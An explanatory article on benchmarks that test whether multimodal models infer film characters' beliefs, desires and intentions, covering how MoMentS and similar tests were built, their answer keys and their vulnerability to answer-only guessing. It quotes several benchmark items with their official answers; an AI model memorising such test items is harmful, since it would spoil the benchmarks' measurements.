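# Testing whether multimodal models can infer film characters' mental states

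## What does a film-based test of mental-state inference ask?

A film-based test of mental-state inference shows an AI model all or part of a film and asks what a character believes, wants, feels or intends. The models are multimodal, meaning they are language models that also accept images, video or sound. Most of the tests are benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with an answer key, so anyone can compare a new model's accuracy with that of older ones. Researchers use film because people show what they think in their faces, posture and voices as well as in words, and a written story leaves most of that out. Researchers disagree about what a good score means, because a model may have inferred the characters' mental states from the scene, or it may have found the answers in patterns in the dialogue and the answer options.

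Psychologists call the ability to infer mental states theory of mind. *Belief Without Behavior* (2026) defines it in the usual way, as attributing mental states to oneself and others and using them to explain and predict behaviour. The term comes from a 1978 paper by David Premack and Guy Woodruff on whether chimpanzees have this ability. Ordinary video questions are about what the camera recorded, such as what a woman has in her hand. A theory-of-mind question might ask why she is hiding it, which has to be inferred because no frame contains the answer. *Video-Only ToM* (2026) likewise distinguishes describing a video from inferring the intentions, beliefs and knowledge of the people in it.

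### The seven abilities

*MoMentS* (Villa-Cueva, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,335 multiple-choice questions about 168 short films. It sorts them under the seven headings of ATOMS (Abilities in Theory of Mind Space), a scheme that the psychologist Cindy Beaudoin and colleagues published in 2020 after reviewing theory-of-mind measures for young children. The examples below come from the benchmark and are slightly shortened. The last column gives the number of questions tagged with each heading.

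| Ability | What it covers | Example question | Correct answer | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | What a person knows or does not know, given what they could see or hear | Why is the soldier interested in the boy's bottle? | He does not know what is in it and wants to find out | 329 |
| Emotions | Emotional responses, how they change, and hidden or complex ones | How do the old woman and the young woman feel as they talk? | The younger is annoyed, the older angry | 599 |
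| Desires | Preferences, conflicting wants, and actions that follow from them | What does the girl want after passing the group and reading the sign? | To go into the establishment, which appeals to her | 386 |
| Beliefs | True and false beliefs and how they affect action | What does the woman with the ponytail think of the man watching TV? | That he is aggressive | 379 |
| Intentions | Goals, motives and reasons for acting | Why does the old man hand over a beer and leave the cabin? | He wants the bearded man to follow him and talk outside | 1,026 |
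| Percepts | What a character can or cannot perceive | Why did the long-haired woman not protect herself from the man? | He came up behind her and she did not see him | 316 |
| Non-literal communication | Humour, sarcasm, deception and other speech with a meaning beyond the literal | Why does the young man in white ask the man in blue about liking his work? | He is being sarcastic and wants to annoy him | 222 |

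The tag counts add up to 3,257, well over the number of questions, because a question can have several tags. The example of the soldier and his bottle could equally illustrate desires. About 44% of all questions have the intentions tag, so the overall score depends heavily on questions about motives. None of the seven examples is about predicting what a character will do next, although prediction is half of the definition.

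The beliefs example also differs from what a psychologist would expect of a belief question. The woman thinks the man is aggressive. If he is, a model that just describes him gets the item right without representing her view of him. Classic belief tests prevent this by making the belief false. The scheme allows for false beliefs, and some of the 379 questions may well involve them, but the beliefs tag does not guarantee that a question does.

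*CoMMET* (2026) also uses ATOMS. It builds on picture-booklet stories from psychology, covers the same seven mental states, and adds moral reasoning.

### What a model receives

Each item consists of a stretch of film, a question and four options. One option is correct and the other three are distractors, wrong answers that the writers tried to make plausible. A model that picks at random scores 25% on average. The stretch of film is either a focused context window, which holds only the immediate context of the question, or a full context window, which runs from the start of the film. Both end at the moment the question is about, and the prompt states this, so the question writer doesn't need phrases such as "after she finds the letter", which could hint at the answer.

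Villa-Cueva and colleagues gave 64 evenly spaced still frames to each model that takes video without sound. The average full window lasts 388 seconds, so the model gets about one frame every six seconds and can miss a quick glance at a door. The average focused window lasts 42 seconds, which reduces the gap between frames to about two thirds of a second.

The benchmark distinguishes three types of model by what they take in:

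- Video models take frames and text. They have no access to sound, so the dialogue reaches them as a transcript. The six in the original tests included LLaVA-Video and InternVL 2.5, each in a small and a large version.
- Audiovisual models take frames, text and sound, and can therefore get the dialogue either as a transcript or as the audio itself. Qwen2.5-Omni is one of the three tested.
- Speech models take sound and text without any picture. There were two, Kimi-Audio and Qwen2-Audio.

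All of these models have openly available weights and had come out by early 2025. *Cognitive Chain-of-Thought (CoCoT)* (2025) later tested stronger models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, on the same questions.

The transcript is machine-made and rough. WhisperX, a speech-recognition program, transcribed the dialogue, and a second program identified the speakers. When Villa-Cueva and colleagues compared the output with human transcripts of 50 films, the word error rate was 20.6%, or about 21 wrong, missing or added words for every hundred spoken. For 36.3% of the speaking time, the output either missed the speech or gave it to the wrong speaker. The second figure seems more worrying for this kind of test, because a question about who knows a secret depends on who told it to whom, and a model that relies on the transcript may attribute the words to the wrong person. The transcript also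 leaves out tone of voice, sighs and background noise.

Other tests present the scene differently. *Mind the Motions* (2025), a test on everyday body language, gives the model up to 32 frames from a four-second clip, or eight a second, and up to a minute of script that includes sighs and laughter. A model would be much more likely to catch a shrug in that clip than in six minutes of film at 64 frames. Scores from the two tests would differ for that reason alone, regardless of how well the models infer mental states.

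### One item in detail

In one of the benchmark's sample items, a woman tells a little girl that she cannot come on the journey, and the question is why the woman says this. The four options are that she wants the girl to become independent and strong, that she is telling a white lie to hide that she will soon be leaving the girl, that she feels guilty about being busy with her career, or that she is hinting that growing up means doing most things alone. The item's ability tag is non-literal communication. Annotators also gave it two cue tags, one for facial expression or gaze and one for speech, to mark the signals the answer depends on.

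Someone who has read the item without seeing any of the film can still infer a good deal. The question alone shows that there is talk of a journey, that the woman is going and the girl is not, and that the stated reason may be incomplete. The career option introduces a job mentioned nowhere else in the item. The first and last options are similar, since both are about growing up. The white-lie option has the most plot, and anyone who has seen a few family dramas will know the scene in which a parent describes a death or a long absence to a child as a trip.

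The white lie is the most likely answer, though the item's tags do not settle it, since a hint about growing up would also count as non-literal communication. The item printed beside it, apparently about the same film, provides better evidence. Its question is why the woman starts taking down sticky notes, and its options include bad news about her illness and fear of the future. Even a wrong option about her motives would probably match the facts of the plot. If she is seriously ill, "journey" is a euphemism. A model answers each item separately, so it does not have this evidence.

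Instead, the model gets the scene. The two items have focused windows of 10 and 17 seconds, enough for a line or two of dialogue and a reaction. The transcript would supply the woman's words, and her face and voice would show whether she is brisk, as a parent teaching independence might be, or struggling to keep her composure. This kind of item looks like a good test of whether a model uses the picture, because the transcript of a lie, taken literally, suggests the wrong answer. The illness may come up in those few seconds or only in the minutes before. If it comes up only earlier, a model with the focused window has to infer it or answer without it.

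A model could therefore choose the white lie as its answer by noticing the woman's expression, remembering an earlier scene, or recognising a familiar plot from the wording of the options, and it would get the same mark in each case.

### From false-belief stories to films

The older tests gave the experimenter much more control over such routes. In the best-known one, the Sally-Anne test, Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes out, Anne moves it to a box, and Sally comes back. The story has almost nothing else in it. The child has to say where Sally will look for the marble. The right answer is the basket, because Sally did not see the move. A child who says the box, where the marble really is, gets it wrong.

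Researchers turned simple stories of this kind into written question sets for language models, but the Sally and Anne story appears many times in the internet text used to train them. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, cites work by Tomer Ullman in which language models failed after trivial changes to the classic tasks, and reports that most writers on the subject reached sceptical conclusions. That work concerned older models, but success on a famous story still cannot by itself show whether a model reasoned its way to the answer or recalled it.

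**Simulated households.** In *MMToM-QA*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2024) moved the false-belief idea into video while keeping the control. They used VirtualHome, a household simulator, to generate 134 videos of one person looking for an object, and wrote 600 two-option questions, half about beliefs and half about goals. An accompanying text describes the rooms and the person's actions. In one example, Emily walks past a wine glass on the kitchen table without taking it. According to the text, there is a cupcake in the microwave and none in the cabinets. The model is asked whether she is looking for a cupcake or a wine glass. The cupcake is more likely, because she could already have taken the glass.

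The reasoning has an explicit form. Jin and colleagues also built a solver that compares hypotheses about a person's goal g and belief b by this rule:

P(g, b | states, actions) ∝ P(g) · P(b₀) · ∏ π(aₜ | g, bₜ) · P(bₜ | bₜ₋₁, sₜ)

Here π(aₜ | g, bₜ) is the probability that a rational person with that goal and belief would take the action seen at step t. The last term is the probability that the belief would have changed as supposed, given the state of the room sₜ. P(g) and P(b₀) are the starting probabilities of the goal and the initial belief. Multiplying these terms over all the steps favours the hypothesis that makes the person's behaviour least surprising. This calculation is possible in a simulator because the program records every object and action.

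This kind of control makes errors informative. In some questions, a person is about to open a container that holds the object they are assumed to be looking for. In others, the container doesn't hold the object, but the right answer is still that the person thinks it does. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023, scored 94% on the first kind and 13% on the second, where random guessing would score 50%. Jin and colleagues concluded that the model confused what the person believed with what was true. The average of the two scores, 53.5%, would look like guessing.

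Shi, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *MuMA-ToM*, added a second person. Their benchmark has 225 interactions and 900 three-option questions, divided equally among beliefs about the physical world, social goals (helping, hindering or acting independently) and beliefs about the other person's goal. With two people, the same action can fit different social intentions. Suppose John asks Mary where the beer is, she sends him to the coffee table, and he finds it there. She may have been helping, or she may have tried to mislead him and been wrong about where the beer was. The question removes this ambiguity by specifying her intention. It asks where Mary is least likely to have believed the beer was if she was trying to hinder John. The answer is the coffee table, because she sent him there. According to *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* (2026), the benchmark's generator systematically varies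 goals, initial beliefs and social intentions so that a question can isolate one inference.

MuMA-ToM also splits the evidence between channels. A conversation may give the first half of the story and the video its outcome. Shi and colleagues criticized MMToM-QA because each channel covered every aspect of the activity, which made it hard to tell which channel a model's information came from. The human results for MMToM-QA only partly support this criticism. People scored 93.0% with video and text, 82.5% with text alone and 68.9% with video alone, so the channels overlapped a lot but neither was enough on its own.

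This control limits what the tests cover. MMToM-QA is entirely about people looking for household objects, and Jin and colleagues listed emotions among the things they still wanted to add. Shi and colleagues acknowledged that their activities were synthetic and called for a test set of real videos. Both simulated tests remain in use, and *Who Knows What* (October 2026) evaluates its method on them.

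**Clips of real people.** Social-IQ, whose first version appeared in 2019, is older than either household test. It asks multiple-choice questions about YouTube videos of real-life interactions. These show real faces and voices, along with embarrassment, politeness and teasing, which no household simulator produces. However, there is no record of what the people in the videos actually thought, so the answer key depends on annotators' judgement, and nobody can rerun a conversation with one fact changed. The clips are also short. Social Genome, a descendant of Social-IQ with 272 videos and 1,486 questions by the count in *PsycheMME* (2026), has clips of at most a minute. Social-IQ's answer options were also biased enough for models to pick many right answers without any clip.

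A short film of 10 to 20 minutes includes the history that a one-minute clip lacks. A viewer can learn early on that a woman is ill and use that to interpret a later scene in which she talks to a child about a journey. The story is also self-contained. The compilers of the film collection used in MoMentS found that language models had less prior knowledge of these films than of the sitcom *Friends*.

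Villa-Cueva and colleagues describe their material as real-world video with human actors, but the scenes are scripted, and a director has usually framed and cut them so that an audience will understand what a character feels. Inference from film may therefore be easier than inference from life. The film also has no second version in which the woman is healthy and the journey is a holiday, a comparison that a simulator could easily produce. The household tests take their answers from the program that moved the characters, while the answer to a film question is one annotator's reading of the scene, checked by colleagues.

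## How are questions written from short films?

The 168 films in MoMentS come from SF20K, a collection of 20,143 amateur short films that Ghermi, Wang and colleagues gathered from YouTube and Vimeo for *Long Story Short* (2024). Within SF20K, Villa-Cueva and colleagues name the YouTube channel Omeleto as their source. The films last 14.6 minutes on average. 144 are in English, and the other 24 are in 11 languages, most often Russian (six films) and Spanish (five). The benchmark links to the films on YouTube instead of providing copies, so if an owner takes a film down, anyone who has not already seen it can't use its questions.

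### Why little-known films?

A language model may be able to answer questions about a famous film's plot without the video, because its training text probably included synopses, reviews and subtitles. Ghermi and colleagues call this data leakage. To measure it, they gave models only a film's title and a question about the film, then counted the right answers. The models had to write their own answers rather than choose from four options, which made lucky guesses less likely.

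GPT-4 answered 71.3% of questions correctly on MovieQA, an older question set about commercial films. In the 2026 journal version of the paper, it scored 18.3% on the SF20K test set, which covers about 20 hours of short films. Some of that 18.3% could be guesswork, because questions often contain clues to their answers. The researchers therefore removed the title, and then replaced the characters' names with neutral labels.

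| What GPT-4 received | MovieQA (commercial films) | SF20K test set (short films) |
|---|---|---|
| Title and question | 71.3% | 18.3% |
| Question without the title | 53.9% | 17.1% |
| Question without title or names | 31.4% | 15.9% |

The title and names added 40 points to GPT-4's score on the commercial films but only 2.4 on the short ones, so GPT-4 seems to have got most of its right answers about the short films from the wording of the questions.

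Attaching the title of a random commercial film to each question lowered accuracy on the short films to 8.5%, presumably because the model answered about the film it knew. Using the title of another amateur film instead made almost no difference (16.7% accuracy).

Ghermi and colleagues also generated questions about the 50 most popular films of each year. Given only the title, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered over 80% of the questions correctly for films released before 2021, and noticeably fewer for films released after their training data ended. Most of the newer films that didn't show this drop were ones like *Dune: Part Two* and *Wicked*, whose stories were already famous. Both models did badly on the short films, regardless of release year.

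This is good evidence that GPT-4 had not learned about the films in training. It is weaker evidence about the models people test today, because the films have stayed on YouTube and newer models have had more opportunity to be trained on them. SF20K also includes a public training set, and Ghermi and colleagues trained a model on questions about 19,676 of the films. Other models trained on that set may well have been trained on films from MoMentS, though with different questions. Before testing a 2026 model, it would be worth repeating the title-only check on the 168 films. The wording of MoMentS questions helps a little, because they refer to characters by description ("the woman with the ponytail") and so contain no names for a model to recognise.

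### Choosing films by synopsis

Some short films have too little interaction between characters to support questions about their mental states. To find suitable films, Villa-Cueva and colleagues gave GPT-4o each film's synopsis and captions. They told it to act as a film critic and psychologist, listed the seven abilities, and asked it to rate from 0 to 100 how likely the film was to involve theory of mind. They then chose from the highest-rated films and divided their selection among the annotators.

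Using GPT-4o to screen films from their synopses and captions saved a lot of viewing, but it may have favoured stories that come across well in words. A film in which two people fall out through looks and silences could have a dull synopsis and almost no captions. Any such bias would make it somewhat easier for a model to do well from the transcript. The researchers do not appear to have compared the films they kept with the ones they rejected, so the size of any effect is unknown.

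### Two pilots

For the first pilot, the researchers recruited native English speakers with university degrees through Prolific, a website where paid participants sign up for studies. Each person wrote questions, correct answers and distractors for all seven abilities. They produced 268 question sets, many of them poor. Some had grammatical mistakes, and others asked about the plot, which a viewer can often follow without considering what the characters think. The writers often labeled questions with the wrong ability, and models could answer more than half of the questions correctly without the film.

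Villa-Cueva and colleagues mostly blamed the way they had organised the work. Prolific's time limits put participants under pressure, and its messaging system made it hard for them to ask questions. Seven abilities were too many to learn at once. Participants also put most of their effort into writing the questions, leaving little for the distractors. Even experts found it hard to write better distractors, and when the researchers rewrote some themselves, models could still guess too many answers.

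For the second pilot, the researchers hired seven undergraduates in psychology and the social sciences. Each student covered two or three abilities, writing questions in the first week and distractors in the second. They worked on a purpose-built website where a language model flagged sets of options that made the answer too easy to guess. The researchers reviewed the work every week and kept in touch with the students through group messages. This pilot produced 350 questions, which they considered high-quality, and they kept most of the procedure for the main round.

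The recruits, workload, timetable and software all changed between the two pilots. The improvement therefore shows that the changes worked as a whole, but someone building a similar test can't tell from it whether a single change, such as hiring psychology students, is worth the extra trouble.

### Six weeks of annotation

Sixteen annotators, all between 20 and 30 years old, wrote the final questions over six weeks. Twelve were undergraduates in psychology and the social sciences, two were computer scientists and two were clinical psychologists. Each again had two or three abilities to write questions about, and had to watch a whole film before writing about it.

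The annotators alternated weekly between writing questions with their correct answers and writing distractors (wrong answer options) for their colleagues' questions. While writing distractors, they could flag questions they found badly written or too subjective. Members of the research team reviewed the questions and distractors and sent comments back for revision. They looked especially for distractors that someone could defend as technically correct. A sociologist on the project helped refine the written guidelines.

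Because each of the sixteen annotators wrote questions for only two or three abilities, each ability had about five to seven writers on average. If models find the belief questions harder than the emotion questions, part of the difference may come from the habits of those few writers. For example, one annotator might prefer questions that depend on a single glance, while another might prefer questions about motives that a character explains aloud two lines later.

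The annotators earned 17 Canadian dollars (roughly 12 US dollars) an hour, with small weekly bonuses for steady progress and 150 US dollars for the best work. The main round cost 8,745 US dollars, or about $3.75 per question, which is a modest budget for questions that are supposed to depend on a subtle reading of a scene. Even if none of it had gone on bonuses, it would have paid for only about 18 minutes of work per question. In that time, one person had to watch the scene and write the question and its answer, and another had to get to know the scene well enough to write three believable wrong answers.

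### The finished question set

The published benchmark has 2,335 questions, about 14 per film. The count in the first preprint, from July 2025, was 2,344. Questions average 12.6 words, correct answers 14.6 and distractors 15.0. The correct option in a multiple-choice test is often the longest because its writer has taken care to make it precise. Here the average lengths are so close that a model that always chose the longest option would probably gain little, although the correct answer to a single question can still be noticeably longer than the distractors.

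Scores are less certain for abilities with far fewer questions. For a model that gets half the questions right, the 95% margin of error is about 3 percentage points on the 1,026 questions about intentions and 6.6 points on the 222 about non-literal communication, such as sarcasm and deception. A five-point gap between two models on the non-literal questions could easily be due to chance.

The preprint and the published paper also illustrate the abilities differently. In the preprint, Villa-Cueva and colleagues illustrate belief with the question of why a mother pretends to be surprised by a birthday cake. The answer is that she thinks her daughter believes the cake is a surprise, although the mother helped to plan it. Answering requires tracking one person's belief about another's false belief. The published paper instead uses the item about the woman who thinks a man is aggressive, which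 comes from the benchmark itself and so is a better guide to what the annotators wrote.

### Who decides which answer is right?

The person who writes a MoMentS question also writes its correct answer. The colleague who adds the distractors has to know that answer, and reviewers on the research team comment on the question and answer together. This checking will catch a careless or far-fetched answer, but is less likely to catch one that seems reasonable once suggested, even though a fresh viewer would not have chosen it. Villa-Cueva and colleagues list having a single annotator per question as a limitation of the benchmark and say they could not afford more.

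They later had three people answer 100 randomly chosen questions after seeing the film up to that point. The majority choice matched the official answer on 91 questions. On the other nine, either the majority chose a different option or there was no majority. If the sample is typical, the official answer is doubtful for around 200 of the 2,335 questions, though with only 100 sampled, the true figure could be half or nearly double that. Some of the nine may have been viewers' mistakes. Either way, the last few points below 100% are probably a poor measure of a model's ability.

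The sample item about the woman taking down sticky notes shows how several readings can survive. According to the four options, she wants to:

- show that she no longer cares about the notes, since her family doesn't either
- be positive, because her mindset was starting to affect her daughter
- be present in the moment instead of fearing the future
- seem to have moved on from the bad news, to make her family optimistic

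The last three motives are hard to separate. A mother who wants to stop living in fear may want it partly for her daughter's sake, and she may act braver than she feels. The film may well contain evidence that favours one motive, such as a line of dialogue or the way she looks at the girl. If it doesn't, the official answer is the motive one annotator found most convincing.

The instructions to annotators make partly right distractors more likely. Annotators had to make distractors as plausible as possible, and the most plausible wrong explanation of someone's behaviour is often partly right. The rule against technically correct distractors is meant to prevent this, but it relies on reviewers agreeing on when a partly right answer counts as correct. The scoring also gives no partial credit, so a model gets zero whether it picks the answer that the woman is thinking of her daughter or the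 answer that she doesn't care about the notes.

Multiple choice partly reduces the problem that a scene can have several good readings. The official answer only has to be better than three particular alternatives, so other good readings cause trouble only if they appear among the options.

Twelve of the annotators were from Canada and four from Mexico, and Villa-Cueva and colleagues acknowledge that most of the films reflect Western norms. Cultures differ in how openly people show anger and in whether a refusal is final or merely polite. When a scene depends on such things, the official answer is what a young North American viewer took it to mean. This seems most worrying for the 24 films in other languages. Most of them have subtitles in the picture, and the annotators presumably relied on these for films in languages they didn't speak, such as the three in Persian. A viewer from Iran might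 reasonably choose a different option from the annotator and be marked wrong.

Models scored about as well on these films as on the English ones, but this is not very reassuring because the same group of annotators wrote the answers for both. A model that had learned social conventions mainly from English-language text would tend to share the annotators' assumptions and score higher as a result.

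### Questions generated from annotated films

Writing 14 questions per film by hand is slow. The main alternative is to describe a film's events and its characters' mental states once in a structured form, then have a language model turn the description into questions. *R^3-VQA* (2025) does this for short YouTube clips and also includes questions written by people, so the two kinds can be compared. *MovieGraph-ToM* (2026), a benchmark by Wei, Ni and colleagues, automates far more of the work and uses feature films.

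| | MoMentS | *R^3-VQA*, human-written | *R^3-VQA*, generated | MovieGraph-ToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 168 short films | 316 clips, under three minutes each | The same 316 clips | 30 feature films |
| Origin of the questions | Trained annotators | Members of the public | GPT-4o, from experts' notes | A graph drafted by Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Check on the answers | Peers and the research team | Two experts, who must both approve | The experts who made the notes | Other models, then an expert or judge model if they disagree |
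| Number of questions | 2,335 | 316 | 4,840 | About 65,600 |
| Questions per film or clip | 14 | 1 | 15 | About 2,200 |

The R³-VQA team recruited 201 people, most of them through Prolific, and asked them to find a YouTube clip and write a question about it that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro would answer incorrectly. Each question had one correct answer, four wrong ones and a written explanation. Participants submitted 667 questions that the model got wrong. Two experts then checked each question independently, and 316 passed. Many of the rejected questions had more than one plausible answer, depended on outside knowledge or had nothing to do with mental states. More than half of the questions were rejected, so a single annotator's work clearly needs checking, although these participants had far less training than the MoMentS annotators.

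Next, the experts wrote out a causal chain for each clip. In one clip, a man holds out his hand to greet someone who doesn't notice, so he touches his own head instead to hide his embarrassment. A third man sees this and pats him on the shoulder, and the first man shrugs it off. Each event and mental state is a node in the chain, and links connect causes to effects. GPT-4o then wrote one question for every node, such as how the man feels when nobody takes his hand. For every link, it wrote one question about the cause and one about the effect. The experts corrected or deleted the bad questions.

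The main advantage is that readers can trace every question to a written claim about the scene and dispute that claim. A MoMentS item has no such record of why its answer is right. The drawback is that GPT-4o can only write questions about what the experts wrote down. The chains contain 477 emotions and only 42 desires, so the benchmark provides very little evidence about desires.

GPT-4o, given the clips with subtitles, correctly answered 82.6% of the generated questions and 48.7% of the human-written ones. The R³-VQA team attributes the difference to the extra reasoning steps the human-written questions require. That may be partly true, but the team also kept only the human-written questions that another strong model got wrong, which would make them hard for GPT-4o whatever they were about. This filter also tends to keep questions whose official answer is debatable, since a sensible model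 will often be marked wrong on them. The experts' checks must have removed many of these, but some probably remain, since people scored 80.1% on the human-written questions and 90.9% on the generated ones.

The filter was also noisy. When the team later retested Gemini 1.5 Pro on the same 316 questions, this time with subtitles, the model got between 35% and 40% right, well above the 20% expected from guessing. It had apparently failed some of them the first time by chance or because it didn't have the dialogue.

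**Graphs of whole films.** Wei and colleagues started from screenplays and still frames of 30 films, and used the subtitles to match each part of the script to its place in the film. Gemini 2.5 Pro then proposed statements about each scene, such as that a character believes an event has happened, together with the evidence. At least two other models checked each statement. Statements they agreed were sound went into a graph of the film, and a human expert or a specially trained judge model settled disagreements. This process kept 48,406 of the 103,232 proposed statements about mental states (46.9%), but only a quarter of the proposed causal links between events. The questions were based on these graphs.

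No team of human annotators could write 65,600 questions on MoMentS's budget. The drawback of using models instead is that people mainly see the cases where the models disagree. Models trained on similar text often make the same mistakes, and if Gemini misreads a scene and both checkers accept its answer, the misreading becomes the official answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro also got the highest score on the finished benchmark, 92.0%, ahead of GPT-4.1 with 89.8%. It may simply have been the best of the ten models tested, but it had an advantage wherever its own reading of an ambiguous scene had become the official answer. The paper's statistics also need some care, because its averages per film fit 39 films instead of 30.

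The two versions of SF20K's test set give a rough idea of what human writers add. For the first, GPT-4 wrote questions from synopses and people removed the bad ones. GPT-4 could answer 32.8% of these when given neither the film nor its title. For the later version, people wrote the questions themselves, and the figure dropped to 17.1%. The two versions cover different sets of films, and GPT-4 may find its own questions unusually easy, so not all of the drop is due to the human writers. Still, a writer who watches the film can ask about details that no synopsis mentions, such as a look.

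Automatic methods also tend to use famous films. The MovieGraph-ToM procedure needs a screenplay, and screenplays are much easier to find for commercial features than for amateur shorts. Commercial features are also more likely to be covered in a language model's training data. Wei and colleagues removed their own annotations from the models' input during the test, but a model could still use plot details from its training.

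## Can the right answer be guessed without the film?

A model can often pick the right option in a multiple-choice test without seeing the film, because the question and the options contain clues. Some clues only require general knowledge. For example, people who whisper usually want to keep something from someone, and a model trained on a lot of fiction will have learned this. Other clues come from patterns in how people write the options, which researchers call answer-set bias. To measure how much both kinds of clue help, researchers give the model only the question and the options and calculate the share it answers correctly, called its question-only accuracy. With four options, random guessing would score 25%.

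Answer-set bias is hard to avoid because annotators take the right answer from a scene but have to invent the distractors, which can easily turn out vaguer or more dramatic. A distractor may also look out of place, like the career option in the item about the woman's journey. A shrewd test-taker would rule out that item's two options about growing up as well, since they mean nearly the same thing and only one option can be right. Sometimes a word from the question recurs only in the right answer. MoMentS balances the lengths of the options, which removes only one of these clues.

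Writers tend to miss these clues because they read the options with the scene in mind. This may be why even the pilot distractors that Villa-Cueva and colleagues rewrote themselves still gave away answers.

### Social-IQ and its repair

The first version of Social-IQ has 6,090 questions about 1,015 videos, with answer options written by crowdworkers. In *DeSIQ*, Guo, Li and Haffari (2023) trained a small language model, T5-small, to tell the right options from the wrong ones. They then tested it on 762 other questions, showing it only the answer options and not the questions, videos or transcripts. T5-small picked the right option every time, whether it had two or four to choose from. On Social-IQ 2.0, whose questions are almost all new, it scored 63.4% with four options.

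T5-small was not given the questions, so it cannot have been matching answers to them. To find out how it was choosing answers, Guo and colleagues moved options between questions and tested it again.

| Change to the four options | Social-IQ | Social-IQ 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 100% | 63.4% |
| Wrong options from another question in place of the wrong ones | 99.97% | 59.7% |
| Right answer to another question in place of the right one | 100% | 62.4% |
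| Right answers to other questions in place of the wrong ones | 25.0% | 24.7% |
| Wrong option from another question in place of the right answer | 23.8% | 23.7% |

In the third row, the "right" option no longer answered the question, but T5-small still chose it every time on the first Social-IQ. It had learned to recognise right answers as a type, so it could only guess when all four options were of the same type. The experiment doesn't identify which wording the model relied on, so it gives question writers little help in avoiding the problem.

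Guo and colleagues built DeSIQ by applying one of these changes to the whole benchmark. They replaced every wrong option with the right answer to another question, from either the same video or a different one, so that every option had been written as a right answer. Given only the four options, T5-small's accuracy fell to about 34%, and to 28.1% on the repaired Social-IQ 2.0.

The repair introduced a new clue, because the right answer to one question often makes no sense as an answer to another. If the question is why a man looks sad, an option beginning with "yes" can't be right. T5-small could make little use of this clue at first, because the software encoded the question and each option separately. When Guo and colleagues combined them into one text, the model scored about 62% on both four-option versions of DeSIQ, still without any film. Adding the video raised this to 72.7% on the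 version with options from different videos and lowered it to 56.6% on the other. They ran each experiment only once, so the smaller differences may be noise.

Guo and colleagues call DeSIQ unbiased but acknowledge that models can learn some shortcuts from its questions and answers. "Unbiased" seems fair for the options alone, but it doesn't fit a test on which a small model gets 62% without the film.

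### Checking distractors as people write them

Villa-Cueva and colleagues tried to prevent the bias instead of repairing it afterwards, with the automatic check on their annotation website. When an annotator proposes three distractors, the software does the following:

1. It shuffles the right answer and the distractors.
2. It sends the question and the shuffled options to a language model, without the film or transcript, and records the model's choice.
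3. It repeats both steps until it has six choices.
4. It flags the set as biased if at least five of the six are right.

Shuffling the options is necessary because a model may favour a position in the list. A model that always chose the first option would otherwise get the question right whenever the correct option came first. Villa-Cueva and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini for the first 800 questions, then switched to the stronger GPT-4o because the check had turned out to be fairly cheap. About a third of the benchmark therefore had a weaker check.

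How strict is the rule? Suppose the model picks the right option for a particular question with probability p on every trial, and that the trials are independent. The chance of a flag is then

P(flag) = 6p⁵(1 − p) + p⁶

The first term is the chance of exactly five right choices, and the second is the chance of six. The table also shows the result if four right choices were enough.

| Model's hit rate on the question | Flagged at five of six | Flagged at four of six |
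|---|---|---|
| 25% (random guessing) | 0.5% | 4% |
| 50% | 11% | 34% |
| 60% | 23% | 54% |
| 75% | 53% | 83% |
| 90% | 89% | 98% |

The check catches most sets in which the answer is obvious, but it misses most sets in which the text only makes the right answer more likely than the others. A set with a 60% hit rate, more than double the rate for random guessing, passes 77% of the time. If every set had a 50% hit rate, the check would flag about one in nine, and question-only accuracy on the rest would still be 50%.

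Second attempts make this worse, because if an annotator changes a word or two without removing the clue and resubmits the set, the set gets another chance to pass by luck. A set with a 60% hit rate has a 95% chance of passing at least once in two attempts.

Villa-Cueva and colleagues say they chose the threshold empirically, to balance reliability against the amount of computation. Flagging at four of six would have used the same number of trials and caught more than half of the sets with a 60% hit rate. But annotators would have had to spend time rewriting more sets, including about 4% of the unbiased ones.

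The calculation may overestimate how many biased sets passed the check. GPT-4o might nearly always choose the same answer to a question, whatever the order of the options. Most hit rates would then be close to 0% or 100%, and few sets would fall in the range where the check is unreliable. The distribution of the six-trial counts would show whether this is so, but Villa-Cueva and colleagues do not report it.

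The check also detects only one kind of bias. A set passes if the model is right zero times out of six, which happens when one distractor is much more attractive than the right answer. Annotators who wanted their sets to pass therefore had a reason to write such distractors. If many did, the right answer would tend to look less likely, and a model could learn to choose answers on that basis. There is no evidence that this happened, but the check could not have detected it.

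### How often do models still guess right?

Villa-Cueva and colleagues measured the question-only accuracy of four multimodal models on the finished benchmark, on their first pilot (which had no automatic check) and on Social-IQ 2.0.

| Model | Social-IQ 2.0 | First pilot | MoMentS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 52.5% | 60.6% | 36.1% |
| LongVA 7B | 53.4% | 58.5% | 34.9% |
| LLaVA-Video 7B | 56.2% | 59.5% | 40.1% |
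| InternVL 2.5 8B | 51.4% | 55.4% | 36.3% |

Accuracy averages about 22 points lower on MoMentS than on the pilot, which is a large improvement. Villa-Cueva and colleagues attribute it to the automatic check, though some of it probably came from the other changes they made after the pilot.

These percentages include lucky guesses. Suppose a model either works out the answer from the text or guesses at random among the four options. An accuracy of 35% to 40% would then mean it works out 13% to 20% of the answers. The equivalent share for Social-IQ 2.0 is 35% to 42%. The conversion is rough because real models also rule out some options without settling on one.

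A good test may not need to bring question-only accuracy down to 25%. People's motives are partly predictable, and knowing what people usually want is part of understanding them. To make guessing useless, the question writers would have to choose scenes in which the likely explanation is right no more often than the unlikely ones. People would presumably also beat 25% from the questions and options alone, although Villa-Cueva and colleagues tested people only with the film. It makes sense to compare a model's score with its own question-only accuracy instead of with 25%.

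The figures for MoMentS may also be lower than those a stronger model would achieve, because all four models are small, with seven or eight billion parameters, and larger models have more world knowledge. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o correctly answered 46.6% of the questions in VideoMME, a general video benchmark, without the video. On MMMU, which pairs images with questions that require specialist knowledge, it correctly answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without the images.

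Training could raise the figures further. T5-small got its perfect score after training on Social-IQ's options, whereas the four models had no such training on MoMentS. Brown and colleagues propose a way to measure how much a model could learn from a test's own text. They divide the questions into five parts, train a language model on the text and answers of four, and test it on the fifth. Repeating this for each part gives every question a score from a model that never trained on it.

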